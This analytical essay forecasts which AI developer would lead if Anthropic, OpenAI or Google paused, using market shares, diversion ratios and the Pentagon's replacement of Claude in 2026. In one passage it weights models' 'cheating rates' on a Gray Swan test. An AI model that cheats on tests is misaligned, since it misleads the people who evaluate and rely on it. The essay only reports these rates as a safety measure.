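After six weeks, the quality of each company's unreleased models would be the most useful thing to know. An outside evaluator with access to all three companies could probably replace the wide ranges in that cell with one likely name.

After a six-month pause, unreleased models could no longer keep Anthropic in the lead. Even if it began the pause with a model four months ahead of its public one, OpenAI and Google would both have passed that model at their normal pace. The remaining few per cent covers the chance that both companies slow down.

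The choice between OpenAI and Google is then close. OpenAI is ahead by 59% to 41% on the starting figures, but Google would need to improve only about 6% faster than OpenAI to draw level within six months. It could do that by moving chips from its other businesses to DeepMind or taking over some that Anthropic returned. Google also went from seventh place to first in less than eight weeks this autumn. Evidence that Google was giving DeepMind a larger share of its chips would make Google the favourite.

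Over two years, a difference in pace of less than 2% would close the gap between them. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizons of the best models would grow about a hundredfold, leaving Anthropic's old models far behind. The other developers have their best chance in this case, partly because xAI would at least double its computing power if SpaceX took back the chips it rents to Anthropic. The lead would probably change hands several times, as it did in 2026, so the developer in front at the end might not have been there for long.

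A longer pause also makes it more likely that a developer with a poor safety record takes the lead. If we weight Gray Swan's cheating rates by the midpoint of each range in the table, the leading model's expected rate is 4.1% after a six-week pause, the same as Claude's, and 7.5% after a six-month pause. About half of the 7.5% comes from the "others", whose models are all assumed to cheat as often as xAI's Grok, which is probably too pessimistic.

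### If OpenAI or Google pauses

If OpenAI paused, Anthropic is the developer most likely to lead afterwards. If OpenAI's unreleased model turns out to be the best in the world, Anthropic would probably overtake it within weeks. If Anthropic is already ahead, it would stay there.

Anyone who accepts Anthropic's description of itself as the more careful company should expect a pause by OpenAI to put a safer developer in the lead. This reverses the usual replaceability argument, in which a careful company stops and a careless one benefits. OpenAI could make that argument only by claiming that Anthropic is the less careful of the two. Gray Swan's test gives that claim some support, but the hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute are evidence against it.

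If Anthropic is ahead, a pause by OpenAI would not delay the frontier, because Anthropic would still be working at full speed. The pause would give Anthropic slightly more room for caution, since its nearest active rival would be Google, about six and a half weeks behind, instead of OpenAI, about five weeks behind.

Google would have to improve about 25% faster than Anthropic to catch up in six months, but only 6% faster to catch up in two years. This is why Anthropic's chance falls so much in the last column.

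A pause by Google would also leave Anthropic as the favourite. OpenAI would need to be about 19% faster than Anthropic to catch up in six months. Google supplies computing power to both companies, so its choice of whom to rent to could matter as much as the pause itself.

### The dispute over second place

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI or Google is Anthropic's main rival. Parekh calls Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck". Their best public models are tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index, and investors value each company at about $1.2 trillion. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing, compared with OpenAI's $750 billion.

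*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that the race is now between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its stock market listing and a related private share sale, while OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Pejic thinks stock market investors would value OpenAI well below its last private valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a listing would raise relatively little money and damage confidence in the company. But staying private would cut OpenAI off from the largest source of funds. Google can pay for its own AI work, and it has its own chips, cloud business and products that billions of people use.

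OpenAI's accounts partly support this. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Pejic puts that at 24 times Anthropic's loss. OpenAI recently completed the first $11 billion of a new funding round, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). That would cover about one more quarter of losses at that rate.

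But OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion. Anthropic brought in $17 billion, and its quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying that sales to businesses doubled and consumer revenue rose by 20%. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell from about 150% of revenue to 109%.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are hard to compare. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys access through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own cut, while Anthropic counts the full price. Anthropic's lead in revenue is therefore smaller than it looks. Parekh expects OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach about $70 billion, but Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put the figure at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors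 a month earlier.

Parekh and Pejic mostly answer different questions. Parekh compares the companies as they are now, which is what matters for a pause of six weeks or six months, when rivals must use the models, chips and staff they already have. Money matters more in a two-year pause, and the table puts Google slightly ahead of OpenAI for that length, partly for Pejic's reasons. Even then, his claim that cash often turns directly into better models is too strong. Google had plenty of money in early September, when six developers ranked above it. If OpenAI raised enough to pay for several more years of computing, it would again be the favourite to succeed Anthropic.

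### Where the customers would go

Only one developer can have the most capable model at a given moment, but a paused leader's customers could go to several. Competition authorities face a similar question when two companies want to merge, because a merger does more harm if customers who leave one company usually go to the other. They measure this with the diversion ratio:

diversion ratio from A to B = customers who leave A for B ÷ all customers who leave A

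If 100 customers leave Anthropic and 60 of them choose OpenAI, the diversion ratio from Anthropic to OpenAI is 60%. Good data on who switched to whom is often unavailable, so a common shortcut is to assume that customers divide among the remaining companies in proportion to market share:

diversion ratio from A to B ≈ B's market share ÷ (100% − A's market share)

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending by a venture capital firm, provides market shares. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on access to models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a reason to present the company's position favourably. Its figures give these diversion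 ratios:

| Customers leaving | To Anthropic | To OpenAI | To Google | To others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 80% | – | 13% | 7% |
| Google | 60% | 34% | – | 5% |

Other data produce a more even split. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey that asked 162 businesses whose platform they mainly use to build and coordinate AI agents. OpenAI was named by 33%, Google by 24% and Anthropic by 11%. If customers leaving Anthropic divided in proportion to the other companies' shares, only 37% would go to OpenAI, 27% would go to Google and 36% would go elsewhere. A company can run Claude on another firm's platform, so the survey and Menlo Ventures' report measure different things. A customer that already builds on OpenAI's platform could probably replace Claude more easily than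 one that would have to rebuild its software.

The figures differ again on OpenRouter, where developers can buy many companies' models in one place. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* estimates that OpenAI received 26.4% of spending there, while Anthropic received 17.0% directly and another 6.5% through Amazon's cloud. On 30 November, Google's models earned more than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). This was only one day on one service, whose users can switch models unusually easily. Still, Menlo Ventures' survey took place before Google released its strongest models, so Google would probably now win more than 20% of the customers leaving Anthropic.

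Many businesses wouldn't need to find a new supplier. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. These companies could gradually reduce their spending on Claude as a rival's models improved, without ending their contracts with Anthropic.

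Consumers might choose differently from businesses. About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, and ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. If ChatGPT's users left during a long pause by OpenAI, Google would be well placed to win them through its search engine and phones. Google's share would then be much higher than the 13% that Menlo Ventures' figures imply.

### How money and limited capacity would spread demand

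Suppose a long pause cost Anthropic a fifth of its third-quarter revenue, or $3.4 billion a quarter. Going by Menlo Ventures' market shares, $2.3 billion of that would go to OpenAI, $0.7 billion to Google and $0.4 billion to others. OpenAI's revenue would rise by nearly 25%. Before the cost of serving the new customers, the extra money would equal about a fifth of OpenAI's operating loss. Pejic expects a shortage of money to hold OpenAI back, but he assumes that Anthropic keeps competing with it. A pause by Anthropic would ease that shortage.

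OpenAI might not have enough chips to serve all those customers. If it could take on only $1.5 billion of the work, the rest would have to go elsewhere:

| Destination | Without a capacity limit | If OpenAI can take only $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.3 billion (69%) | $1.5 billion (44%) |
| Google | $0.7 billion (20%) | $1.2 billion (36%) |
| Others | $0.4 billion (11%) | $0.7 billion (20%) |

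The $1.5 billion limit is invented, but Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that rapid growth in demand has already strained Anthropic's supply of computing power. AI agents add to the strain because one customer can run many of them around the clock. Menlo Ventures reports that agents account for 80% of the text models process on OpenRouter and that their traffic has grown 37-fold since February.

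Anthropic, by contrast, could use the chips freed from training to keep many customers for a while, even with a slightly weaker model. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that businesses have been slow to leave Anthropic's coding agent even though their costs have surged.

Some work would move to open-weight models, but much of the spending would not. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, a customer that moved $1 of work from a closed model to an open-weight one would pay about 19 cents for it. This is why open-weight models account for 19% of American companies' use in Menlo Ventures' figures but only 4% of their spending. The gap is even wider on OpenRouter, where Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open-weight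 models handled 69% of the tokens in one week.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

After a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the US Department of Defense had to replace Claude. Anthropic had not paused, but the department faced the same problem customers would face if a leading developer stopped selling its models.

Anthropic had been the only major AI company with approval for classified military systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). It wanted its contract, worth up to $200 million, to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon then formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

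OpenAI agreed to supply a replacement for classified systems within about a day. Sam Altman later admitted that the announcement had been rushed, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% that Saturday. The work itself moved much more slowly:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early March | The military reportedly used Claude in the Iran war despite the ban |
| 20 March | A Marine Corps official said the service would not use Claude in Maven, a military data system |
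| June | The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements |
| 31 August | ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work |
| 10 September | A senior official said about 90% of classified work had moved |
| Early October | The Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products |

The March entries come from Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026) and Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described the tests in June. The additions to the portal come from Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

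The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude completely, even though it had a government order, an agreement with a new supplier and three large developers to choose from. It may have depended on Claude for longer than officials admitted. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But BBC sources said the military was still actively using Claude to analyse data about a week before the October announcement (hronika.info, *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту*, 2026). That analysis ran through Maven, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

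No single company inherited all of Anthropic's military work. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. He was defending a decision he had helped carry out, so this is weak evidence about quality, but it does show that OpenAI and xAI both gained users. Small defence companies also benefited. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that within six weeks of the ban, generals and investors were calling AI start-ups that had previously struggled for attention. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon now wanted several, partly because the leading developer changes so often.

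xAI gained military users even though it was not the leader and had little chance of taking the lead soon. A customer doesn't always need the most capable model, and may care more about speed, price or contract terms. The Pentagon wanted suppliers that would allow any lawful use, so a company's willingness to accept fewer restrictions probably helped it win the work. Most businesses leaving a paused developer would have no such demand, but a government that did could move its work to a less cautious supplier long before that supplier reached the frontier.
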